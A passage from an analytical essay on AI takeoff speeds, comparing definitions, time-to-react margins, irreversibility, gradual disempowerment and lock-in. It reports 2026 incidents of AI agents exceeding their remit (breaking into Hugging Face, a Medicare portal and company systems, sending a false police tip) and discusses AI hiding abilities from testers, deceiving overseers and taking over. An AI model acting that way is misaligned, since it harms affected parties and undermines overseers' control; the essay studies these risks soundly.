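Kokotajlo, in an analysis for the research project AI Impacts, applied Christiano's test to estimates of world output going back thousands of years to see whether a fast takeoff would have any precedent. He looked for times when output doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long, and found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having doubled in any earlier period of 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The Industrial Revolution doesn't qualify. A fast takeoff by this test would therefore be the first in about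 five thousand years, though the figures for the earlier cases are sparse and uncertain.

Yudkowsky doubts that economic output will give warning of a takeoff. Governments can take years to approve a new technology, and he has said seriously that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. A capable AI might also hide its abilities if it expected people to switch it off. In either case, AI's abilities could rise smoothly while output hardly changed. Kokotajlo has since argued against using output to define takeoff, because people could lose control before output accelerates.

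How statisticians measure output also matters. Suppose a basket of goods costs $100, half of it for software and half for haircuts. If AI cuts the price of software to a tenth, the basket costs $55. If AI cuts it to a ten-thousandth, the basket still costs about $50. Measured in baskets, the economy is only about 10% larger in the second case than in the first, though software is a thousand times cheaper.

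Neither a four-year doubling nor a one-year doubling has begun, so Christiano's test has no result yet. People who say that events have already shown takeoff to be slow, or fast, must be using another definition.

Output may also never double in a year. Barnett uses "no takeoff" for the view that AI won't raise world growth very high, perhaps above 30% a year. He names the philosopher William MacAskill as a notable sceptic of takeoff. In support of the view, he points out that growth has slowed since the 1960s despite personal computers and the internet, which people might have expected to transform the economy. This is decent evidence that an impressive invention need not speed up growth. It is less useful for predicting what happens if AI replaces researchers, since computers and the internet left research to people.

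"No takeoff" is compatible with enormous change. A world economy that grew by 25% a year would double in a little over three years and still be below Barnett's threshold. Someone who holds this view can also expect people to build superintelligence, as long as they don't expect growth to become explosive afterwards.

### Years of technology per year

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, prefers to look at physical technology. In a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she takes the average pace of progress over the last twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace the fields would make in each calendar year.

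On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months of fully automating AI research, while physical technology doesn't change much. It then takes months, weeks or even days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI also improves AI, but the loop needs robots, chip factories and the rest of the supply chain, so it speeds up more gradually and people see physical changes before AI can do all of the science. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who aren't worried about AI expect no takeoff at all, and think that AI will speed up research modestly or that research would have stagnated without it.

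Cotra thinks this disagreement about pace lies behind many others, including whether the first country to build human-level AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. If technology advances by 100 years per calendar year, a six-month lead is worth 50 years of progress, roughly the gap between the armies of 1976 and 2026. If AI only doubles the old pace, the same lead is worth one year, which rivals could probably withstand. A local takeoff in Yudkowsky's sense is much easier to imagine if technology moves very fast, because a small head start is enough.

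Her yardstick has an advantage over the AI Futures Project's measures of compressed research, because it compares AI-assisted work with a pace people have already recorded. But if batteries advance by 40 years in a year and rockets by two, there is still no obvious way to say how many years technology as a whole has advanced. The yardstick also lags behind AI's progress. On the fast view, as Cotra notes, a graph of what AI can do would rise rapidly but smoothly throughout, while a graph of physical technology would stay fairly flat and then shoot up.

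### The same takeoffs under each definition

Three invented takeoffs show how far the verdicts can diverge.

In the first, businesses adopt AI quickly and world output follows path A. At the start of the sixth year, a laboratory finds a training method that produces 15 years' worth of past progress in one release. Its system goes from human level to superintelligence in four days, and nobody can control it. Physical technology had been advancing five years per calendar year and now advances 100.

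In the second, thousands of firms improve AI along a steep but steady trend, and their systems go from human level to superintelligence in eight months. Regulators keep most of them off the market until the sixth year, so output follows path B. Physical technology accelerates from its old pace to 60 years of progress per calendar year.

In the third case, one company takes three years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, with no jump along the way. The company keeps its best systems to itself, and by the end nobody can control them. World output never grows by more than 5% a year, and physical technology advances at twice its old pace.

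The table also includes Bostrom's time bands. Cotra doesn't give a cut-off between fast and slow, so the verdicts for her yardstick are approximate.

| Definition | Lone laboratory | Thousands of firms | Quiet company |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system escapes the world's control (Yudkowsky) | Hard | Soft | Hard |
| Jump above the past trend (Grace, Barnett) | Discontinuous, by 15 years | Continuous | Continuous |
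| Four-year doubling before a one-year doubling (Christiano) | Slow | Fast | No verdict, because output never doubles in a year |
| Years of physical technology per calendar year (Cotra) | Fast | Fast | Little or no takeoff |
| World growth above 30% a year (Barnett) | Takeoff | Takeoff | No takeoff |
| Time from human level to superintelligence (Bostrom) | Fast | Moderate | Moderate |

The lone laboratory's takeoff is slow by Christiano's test because older and weaker systems had already doubled the economy, but people would still have only four days to respond. In the case of the quiet company, the rest of the world would lose control while economic growth looked normal.

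## Hard takeoff as a lack of time to react

In the lone laboratory's takeoff, people have four days to respond, which is plenty of time to cut the power to a building but far too little to negotiate a treaty. Some writers therefore call a takeoff hard if it is over before people can respond, however long it takes. On this view, a ten-year takeoff is hard if the only effective response takes eleven years, and a one-week takeoff is soft if people can do everything necessary before the week is over.

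### Counting work instead of days

*Redefining Fast Takeoff* is a 2019 post from discussions at a summer programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. It accepts Bostrom's reason for worrying about speed, that people might be unable to react, but rejects measuring speed in calendar time. A longer takeoff gives people more influence over the outcome in many scenarios, but not in all. The post's main exception is human-level AI that consists of simulated people who care about humanity as much as the originals did. They could think and work much faster than biological people, so humanity as a whole would speed up. The step to superintelligence might then take only a few days and still be a "fully controlled takeoff".

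The post proposes to measure a takeoff by how much work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) humanity can do between human-level AI and superintelligence. A less exotic example is that automation makes every computer scientist 100 times as effective. If the transition then lasts 30 days, it holds

30 days × 100 = 3,000 days ≈ 8 years

of research at the old pace.

That figure assumes that all of the work speeds up. Suppose a typical alignment project used to take 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and programming and 10 spent waiting for test results. If the thinking and programming become 100 times as fast but the waiting takes as long as before, the project takes 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 days. Research is then about nine times as fast, so the 30-day transition allows about nine months of research at the old pace.

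Whether there is time to react also depends on who speeds up. Faster programmers don't help a parliament that needs 200 days to pass a law. If it starts on the first day of a 30-day transition, it will pass the law 170 days after the transition ends. A takeoff could therefore be hard for a legislature even if it is soft for a research team.

The example of the simulated people is less helpful than it looks because it assumes that they fully share humanity's values. Anyone who could guarantee that would already have solved much of the alignment problem. If the fast workers are AI systems that people don't yet trust, someone has to check their work, which would mean reading eight years of alignment research in a month. Unchecked research arguably shouldn't count as work that humanity has done.

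The post suggests two rough measures: the number of AI safety papers published during the transition and people's total economic output in that time. It calls both anecdotal and expresses hope for a better one. An AI could write a thousand safety papers a day without improving safety, and most of what people produce has nothing to do with alignment. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* acknowledges that alignment work is harder to measure than clock time.

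### Economic time and political time

In *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, Baumann proposes two more alternatives to calendar time. One is to measure how much happens during the transition. He argues that if the whole world moved 20 times faster in that period, we would learn little from the number of days it took.

Economic time measures this by growth. Baumann takes the world economy to double about every 20 years at present, so

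economic time = 20 years × number of doublings

A transition in which the economy quadruples lasts 40 years in economic time, even if it takes only five calendar years. In Path A, the invented economy whose output rises from 100 to 617 in six years, output doubles about 2.6 times, which takes a little over 52 years of economic time. The quiet company's takeoff, with three years of growth at 5%, lasts only about four years in economic time. Baumann points out that the measure doesn't work if the economy stagnates or shrinks.

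Political time measures how much the relative power of people, institutions and values shifts. Ten years of political time means ten times as much change as in an average year now. That much change would ordinarily take ten years if power kept shifting in the same direction, but a hundred years if it shifted in random directions, because the total change would then grow only with the square root of time.

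Baumann finds it plausible that a takeoff would be quite fast in calendar time but much slower in economic or political time. He also warns that political change might lag behind a sudden acceleration of growth. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI timescales* doubted that political change and growth move together at all, since Western countries have been unusually stable for fifty years despite high growth, while an economic collapse can cause political upheaval.

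Neither measure captures time to react very well. A coup can shift more power in a night than a decade of elections, but it doesn't give anyone an extra decade to respond. Economic time has a similar problem. If AI produces a century's worth of new technology in one calendar year, Cotra would call the takeoff fast, but by Baumann's measure the transition would be long. Cotra counts the new developments people have to cope with, whereas *Redefining Fast Takeoff* counts the work they can do in response. Economic growth combines the two, so a high figure doesn't show which of them is high.

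Baumann also disagrees with *Redefining Fast Takeoff* about when to start timing takeoff. He expects that once AI matches people even at its weakest skill, it will vastly surpass them at most others, so he treats human-level AI as the end of the transition. He would time the transition from when autonomous AI systems contribute 10% of the world economy to when they contribute 90%. If he is right about the uneven skills, hardly any time may pass between human-level AI and superintelligence, and people would have to do most of the alignment work before AI reaches human level.

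His own end points also have a weakness, because the transition they describe could be complete before the dangerous part begins. The same reader thought AI might replace 90% of today's economic activity, including driving, factory work and grocery jobs, without anything resembling human-level general intelligence.

### How much work is enough

A reader of *Redefining Fast Takeoff* objected in a comment that nobody can say how much work alignment will take. Eight years of research would be more than enough if the problem takes two years, but far too little if it takes fifty. We also don't know how much people could do in a crisis, since countries have often achieved more than they expected, as they did with their output in the Second World War. The reader concluded that anyone who knows neither of these things will ask for more clock time, which is the measure the post set out to replace.

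The best reply is that people can compare takeoffs without knowing how much alignment work is needed. If two takeoffs present the same problem, the one with eight years of alignment work is better than the one with three, whether the problem takes two years or fifty. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, make two recommendations that don't depend on knowing how much work would be enough. They expect a slow takeoff to allow much more safety work, so they recommend pushing towards one where there is any chance to influence the speed. They also recommend that today's safety research focus on fast takeoffs, because so little other work will get done in those scenarios that each extra piece makes more difference.

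We can use the reply to judge which of two takeoffs is harder, but not whether either is hard. The comparison also works only if the alignment problem is the same in both. Simulated people with human values might need much less alignment work than an unfamiliar kind of machine, so a takeoff that allows three years of work could be safer than one that allows eight.

The time required for other responses is much easier to estimate. Nobody knows how long it takes to align a superintelligence, but governments know roughly how long it takes to pass a law, and a company can practise shutting down a data centre to find out how long that takes. We can compare those times with the time available.

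### A test for time to react

Time to react runs from the first clear warning to the last moment at which action still changes the outcome. To see whether a response fits, subtract the time it takes:

margin = time to react − (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

If the margin is negative, the takeoff is hard in this sense. The formula and its examples are the author's own illustration, not an established measure of takeoff.

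The time to react starts on the day the evidence exists, even if nobody looks at it until later. If it started when someone noticed the evidence, the time spent noticing would always count as zero. The time to react ends at the point of no return, the last moment when a response could still work, which may come well before superintelligence.

Suppose there are 60 days between the first warning and the point when a response would be too late. A company's engineers notice the warning after 5 days, the board takes 10 days to decide on a shutdown, and the shutdown takes another 5, so the margin is 60 − 20 = 40 days. If the response is instead a new law that takes 200 days, and the government also notices after 5 days, the margin is 60 − 205 = −145 days. The same takeoff therefore counts as soft if a shutdown would be enough, but hard if a law is needed.

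A government that faces a margin of −145 days can improve it by looking for an earlier warning, or by passing the law in advance with a provision that takes effect when the warning comes. If it passes the law in advance, the 200 days fall before the window opens, and the same takeoff is no longer hard for the government, even though the legislature is no faster.

The date of the first clear warning is the hardest input to estimate, because people rarely agree at the time on what counts as clear. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* cites the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which grants that there may be signs like smoke under a door. Social pressure might keep people who see the smoke from acting until it is too late. In that case, people would notice quickly, and most of the delay would come from deciding.

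### Delays on record in 2026

In 2026, several AI agents did things their developers hadn't intended, and the dates show how long people took to notice and tell others.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it had been affected. OpenAI realised that its own agents were behind the attack only on 20 July, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. That was nine days after the attack, or eleven if it started on 9 July, as Fortune (2026) reports.

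The delay is much longer if we count from an earlier warning. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI later found that the underlying behaviour had emerged more than two months before the incident. But the behaviour may not have been a clear warning in May, even if investigators recognised it as a sign in August.

If the time to react ran from 11 July to the end of the attack on 13 July, OpenAI had two days. By 20 July nine days had passed, so its margin was already −7 days before it had decided anything. Hugging Face did better, ending the attack two days after detecting it.

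The Australian government has released enough correspondence about the Medicare case to separate the time spent noticing, deciding and acting. An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June, American time. According to ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on 10 September. Staff there read the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. OpenAI therefore took up to 55 days to notice and at least 29 more to tell the agency, which then took five days to act.

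The 84-day total before the email, given in Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, runs from an American date to an Australian one. With both dates in Australian time, the total is 83 days.

Gemini, Google's AI model, entered the systems of three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed this on 18 September, between 110 and 140 days later. However, Google detected the incidents in July, one to three months after they happened, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for a public announcement because it believed the safety checks had worked. The date of public confirmation is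 therefore a poor guide to how quickly Google could have reacted.

More cases became public in the autumn. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. It also reports that AI agents tried and failed to get into a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June. The research lab Transluce reported the attempts to the government on 28 September, but could not confidently say whose agents they were.

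For each event, the table shows how much of a 60-day window would remain to decide and act if that event were the first clear warning.

| Event | Date | End of the delay | Delay | Left of 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI traces it to its own agents, 20 July | 9 days | 51 days |
| Access to the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI emails the agency, 10 September | 84 days | None |
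| Gemini's entries into three companies | May | Google confirms them, 18 September | 110 to 140 days | None |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic discloses it, 9 October | 83 days | None |
| Attempts on a Canadian government site | 28 May and 9 June | Transluce reports them, 28 September | 123 and 111 days | None |

These cases are not unusual. Manifold Security, which sells protection against such incidents, has recorded 59 that became public. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure as 70 days, which is also longer than the whole window.

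### From incidents to a takeoff

These figures are a poor forecast of how people would respond to a takeoff, because most of them measure how long companies took to tell someone, and a company can switch off a system long before it tells anyone. OpenAI could also have avoided some of its 29-day delay by writing to Australia sooner. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company has since admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings with Australia before finishing its internal investigation.

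The stakes were low, too. Australian officials classed the Medicare incident as having little impact. The agency's staff read OpenAI's email on a Friday but didn't start checking its claim until the Monday, and they took the portal offline the same day they confirmed the weakness. People who saw a catastrophe coming would probably act much faster than people handling a problem with a statistics portal. Tom's Hardware also reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack on it with help from an AI model that anyone can download, which is some evidence that AI can speed up responders as well as the events they respond to.

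Urgency doesn't help people notice a problem, though, because they can only hurry once they know about it. Reporting deadlines don't help them notice it either. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from the start of 2027 New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. Fischer and Presta doubt that any incident so far clearly meets the legal definition. Even if the Medicare case had met it, the deadline would have been counted from when OpenAI discovered the incident. If that was on 12 August, a report 72 hours later would have come on day 58, leaving two days of the 60.

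The ledger's median could be too low or too high. It leaves out incidents that nobody has found or disclosed, and those may have the longest delays. But OpenAI and Anthropic found some of the listed incidents by searching old records, and a first search of that kind is bound to turn up old cases. Companies that now monitor their agents more closely may notice the next incident sooner.

A takeoff might also be easier to notice than these incidents, in which investigators had to find a few bad actions among an enormous number of ordinary ones. If a laboratory's new model suddenly became much better at research, routine tests would probably show it within days, unless the model hid what it could do. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how quickly the laboratory's staff would notice.

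They are more informative about people outside the laboratory. Governments and rival companies can't respond to a model they don't know about, and in 2026 they often found out months late, sometimes only because a journalist asked. Even after news reached the right country, it could take days to reach the right people. OpenAI's email to Australia went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and nine days passed before anyone told the prime minister's office. With the same delay, the office would have learned of a four-day takeoff five days after it ended.

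## The view that irreversibility is the danger

Some writers think the point of no return, when the time to react ends, matters far more than the speed of the takeoff. They think a takeoff is dangerous to the extent that people can't undo its results, and that speed matters only where it affects how much they can undo.

### Too late before anything happens

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo dates a takeover from the day when the people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it by much. He was thinking about career plans. Someone who starts a long training program in AI safety needs to know whether they will finish in time to help, and it could be too late years before any AI commands an army or runs a government.

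He gives three examples. In the first, a laboratory has a superhuman AI that has not yet left its computers. Nobody knows how to align it, other developers will soon have their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. An AI takeover might take years, but people can no longer prevent it. In the second, the systems are all weak and narrow, but they spread through the economy and improve much faster than safety methods do. They make so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow them down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has left the public so divided that governments will no longer take the risk seriously.

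Kokotajlo quotes a similar remark about existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. The effects of climate change can arrive long after the emissions that cause them, so Ord would focus on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time of the disaster.

The three examples are not equally irreversible. A rival's unaligned superintelligence may leave nobody to try again, but political opposition can collapse after a bad accident, and a divided public can recover. Kokotajlo's definition covers all three because it requires only that people lose most of their influence, not that the outcome be impossible to undo. He also grants that the loss might be spread over several years or have begun already. A point of no return in his sense is therefore often a period in which recovery becomes unlikely, and people living through it may not be able to tell that this is happening.

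### Before the economy speeds up

If people can lose control without noticing, they need some other warning sign. Growth in world output is a popular candidate because Christiano's test for a slow takeoff depends on it. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that this warning may come too late. Better AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but each might require different abilities and follow those abilities after a different delay. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to show that the abilities and the delays are similar.

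He has reasons to expect the point of no return first. AI can't take over much of the world's work until it is cheaper than the people who do it now, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant adviser. Companies also need years to design products, test them and build factories, while Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An unaligned AI might even win without conquest, by persuading officials that its safety training had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Many respected people would be telling the officials the same thing anyway.

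Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. In the year 1000, nobody could have said whether Western or Eastern powers would dominate the world, if either did. He thinks that by 1700 the answer was fairly clear and that non-Westerners could do little to change it.

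The answer is clearer in hindsight than it would have been at the time. In 1700 the Mughal Empire held most of India and the Qing dynasty held China, and Europeans conquered most of Africa only after growth had accelerated. Most colonies later regained their independence, although the peoples who had died out could not recover. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, but it does show that power can shift a long way before growth accelerates, and his argument depends only on that being possible.

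Kokotajlo answers three objections. The first is that every measure is imperfect, and economic output is at least concrete and easy to measure. He would rather have a vague definition of the right thing than a precise definition of the wrong one, and he hopes people will find better measures. The second is that AI will surely have major commercial uses before the point of no return, so people could watch the market value of AI companies instead. He agrees that this would be much better than output. The third is that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so we should expect faster growth to come first. He replies that faster growth might require AI to automate something like 30% of human tasks, and by then it could probably do enough to cause at least one point of no return. This reply shows that we can't be sure which would come first, which was his main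 claim, but it gives weaker support to his view that the point of no return is reasonably likely to.

### Five conditions for a slow takeoff

Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by what the world is like in the period leading up to the first major point of no return. A takeoff is slower the more it meets five conditions:

- There are warning shots, smaller failures that people can learn from.
- The AI systems that matter are diverse, and not all copies of one trained model.
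- Many more people are worried about the risk.
- Progress is spread over many projects.
- The world has already become strange, with new technologies and many important events in quick succession.

A strange world is harder to govern, but the last condition still belongs on the list because a sudden takeoff would happen while the world still looked normal, whereas a slower one would change the world a great deal first.

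Two of Kokotajlo's scenarios show how this definition can disagree with Christiano's. In the first, new technology takes years to spread, so output hardly responds to AI. Profitable products and visible research progress give people plenty of warning, and many projects compete. A deceptive AI then neutralises its opponents before growth picks up, and annual growth later leaps from 3% to 300%. This takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's conditions but fast by Christiano's output test. In the second, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, which makes the takeoff fast by Kokotajlo's conditions. But it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output still doubles in four years before it doubles in one, and the takeoff is slow by the output test.

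By these conditions, events so far point towards a slow takeoff. The attack on Hugging Face was a failure people could learn from, and several companies have comparable systems, though most of those systems share the transformer design and may share its weaknesses. But the conditions describe the period before a point of no return, and nobody knows when that point will come. A secret government project next year could change this conclusion.

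### The first critical try

Warning shots help only if their lessons still apply to the system that could cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky doubts that they will. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he argued that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try".

He argues that people can study weak systems safely because they will survive their mistakes and can correct them. At some level of ability, an unaligned system could kill everyone, for instance by breaking into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, so the first serious mistake at that level would leave nobody to correct it. Developers therefore have to make such a system safe using only what they learned from less able systems, and some problems may not appear in those. For example, a system has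 to be fairly clever before it can behave well merely to mislead its testers.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that aligning a superintelligence is impossible. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work, and that with a textbook from the future containing the simple methods that hold up in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He thinks the problem is so dangerous because people have only one try and a deadline. Computer chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expects five more groups to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can. If the leaders all hold back, they only delay the deadline.

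Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they call the period when AI can't yet kill us "Before" and the period when it can "After". The supplement, which readers quote further in the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, compares the problem to deciding whether a colleague called Bob should be dictator of a country. You could first make him the mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople could still beat him up and take the job away, so you would learn little from his good behaviour there about what he would do with an army.

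This argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. One of its defenders in the same discussion complains that readers keep mistaking it for a claim about hard takeoff. This defender argues that even if progress from Before to After were continuous, developers would still be relying on methods they had tested only Before. Even if AI improved smoothly for twenty years, there would still be a first day on which some system could win.

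In the best reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano grants that there is only one critical try. He rejects the much stronger claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, and he accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two.

Another participant in the *Non-review* discussion develops this reply using the example of Bob. Real AI systems come in generations. Today's Bobs help with short programming tasks, later ones will do the work of an intern and then of a manager, and one might eventually be the mayor of a town. For the disaster to come without warning, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while making mistakes at other tasks. The participant instead expects visible failures that grow larger. People might ignore these failures and still end up in a catastrophe, but they would have had "many shots and missed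 them all".

How reassuring this is depends on whether the failures are independent. If ten generations of AI all secretly want power, and each independently has a 30% chance of giving itself away, the probability that none of them does is 0.7^10, or about 3%. But if every generation stays quiet because it can see that it would lose, ten quiet generations may be little better evidence than one. The book's defenders think that an AI's incentives change when it becomes able to win, and that nobody can convincingly fake that situation in a test. The sceptics answer that a different situation need not produce different behaviour, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

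The incidents of 2026 support the sceptics to some degree, because current systems clearly misbehave where people can eventually see it, but they aren't evidence that developers will fix the underlying cause. Several participants in the discussion complain that developers patch failures one at a time, which makes the numbers look better without showing that the next system is safe. Lawfare's review of the book lists what will happen before the first superhuman system among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. Their conclusion depends heavily on the answer, which determines how much practice people get before the critical try. Practice would improve the odds of success, but people would still have only one try.

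### Losing control without a takeover

Yudkowsky's argument still includes a decisive day. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to lose control without such a day, a sudden jump in ability, or any AI that plans to take over.

The argument starts with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more importantly, these systems can't function without them. Workers have received about 60% of American output for over a century, and their wages largely fund consumer spending, which is about 70% of output. Governments need people to pay taxes and staff the police and army, and soldiers can refuse an order. If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, companies and countries that insist on using people will lose to those that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits might then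 need its citizens as little as some oil-rich states do now.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder case, people stay rich, perhaps on a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy produces or the state decides. In the more extreme case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy.

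People would presumably notice and try to stop this, but the obvious remedies can backfire. If a state taxes AI companies to support everyone who has lost their job, its citizens come to depend more on the state, which depends less on them. Companies with growing profits can also spend more on lobbying and shaping public opinion. The process becomes "effectively irreversible", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, because the means of reversing it weaken as it continues. For example, a strike achieves nothing once the employer has no use for the strikers, and a revolt is hopeless against automated police that detect it in advance.

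In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) gives a more general account of slow disasters. The decisive hypothesis is that the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or ends humanity's prospects. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She quotes Ord as a supporter of the decisive hypothesis because he thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. This can still fit his remark about acting in time, since a disaster can have one decisive moment and then unfold slowly.

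Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Fabricated material has made public debate nearly impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, surveillance is almost everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any one of these problems, but together they leave it so fragile that a modest shock, which it could once have absorbed, brings it down. The collapse may be quick, but people will have been losing the ability to prevent it for years. Kasirzadeh doesn't try to locate the critical thresholds, so a government can't use her account to judge how close it is to one.

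The outcomes also differ. In her scenario, society breaks down, whereas in the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, it may run very well without people. A government that protected its power grid and banks from cascading failures would reduce the first danger a lot but the second very little.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts leave out resistance. In both, feedback loops only make things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without a serious fight. In his view, people respond to what they believe AI will do to them, often before it happens, much as depositors can ruin a healthy bank by expecting it to fail. Fear of AI could therefore produce mass movements and conflict well before the technology matures. He expects AI's spread to branch, stall or reverse rather than follow a steady trend.

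This is a fair criticism of the impression that disempowerment would be smooth, but it does less damage to the claim about irreversibility, because Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance would become less effective. The two views can both be right if the effect of resistance depends on its timing. A general strike in a country that still needs its workers could stop the process, while the same strike twenty years later might not. People would have to resist while their work is still needed, but they often don't organise until they have lost something.

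### How long power could last

Past regimes have rarely been permanent. Dictators die, their successors want different things, and officials stop believing in the cause. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove these sources of change. A regime could store an exact record of its goals in many places and correct any copy that became corrupted. AI systems that don't age could apply those goals to new situations, and other systems could check them for drift. The paper concludes that such a regime could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

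Holden Karnofsky had relied on a similar idea when he argued that this might be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he admitted that his case for lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman supplied much of the missing argument, but they argue only that lock-in is feasible, not that it will happen. It would require someone to gain enough power that no rival could overthrow the institution, and to want it to stay the same, as well as AI that reliably does what the institution wants. Solving the alignment problem would therefore make lock-in easier, even though it would prevent Yudkowsky's disaster.

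### Why people can't go back

"Irreversible" covers several different obstacles, and a safeguard against one may be useless against another.

| Kind of irreversibility | Example | Obstacle to undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Human extinction | Nobody is left to try |
| Informational | Published model weights | Anyone might have a copy |
| Political | Entrenched power | The people or systems in power can prevent it |
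| Practical | Dependence on AI | Stopping costs more than anyone will pay |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. Suppose that a month after a release, testers discover that a model is very good at designing pathogens. The company can withdraw the model that afternoon if it kept the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model over the internet. If it published the weights, it can only ask people to delete their copies. Hosting is only a partial safeguard, because if someone steals the weights, the release becomes irreversible too. Publishing is harmless if the model can't do anything dangerous, and better defences may later reduce the harm from one that can.

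Extinction is the only entry in the table that rules out recovery. People have overthrown entrenched governments, which is why Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had to explain what AI would change. Recovery from dependence is even more a matter of degree. In the invented 2060 scenario, where the world can no longer switch off its AI, a government that had kept some trained staff might still phase it out over fifteen years. But the government would have to want to phase it out, and it might be taking advice from the AI systems it depended on.

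### What waiting is worth

Economists studied irreversible choices long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land without knowing how much people will later value it. We can preserve the land now and still develop it next year, but once we develop it, we can't get the wilderness back. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showing that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose the irreversible option too often because they ignore the value of being able to act on what they learn later.

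Suppose a government is considering whether to let an AI run its power grid. There is an 80% chance that this works and gains 10, and a 20% chance that it goes wrong and loses 30. If the government acts now, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

This is positive, so acting looks worthwhile. But suppose the government could instead wait a year, find out whether the system is safe, and go ahead only if it is. The delay costs 1 if it then acts. The expected value of waiting is

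0.8 × (10 − 1) + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2

Waiting is much better, and it would still be better if the delay cost anything up to 7.5. Now suppose that the government can switch back to the old control system if things go wrong, so that the total loss is 3, including the cost of switching back. Acting now is then worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4

and the government should go ahead without waiting. The probabilities, the gain and the cost of delay are all the same as before, so reversibility alone has changed the right choice. The two options are equal when the total loss is 4.

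In this example, irreversibility matters because it makes a large loss permanent. Acting now would be equally justified whether a loss of 3 were permanent or temporary, and nobody regrets that the eradication of smallpox is hard to undo. The view that irreversibility is the danger is therefore about large losses that people can't undo.

The case for waiting also depends on learning something. If the year's delay revealed nothing and the government then went ahead anyway, the expected value would be

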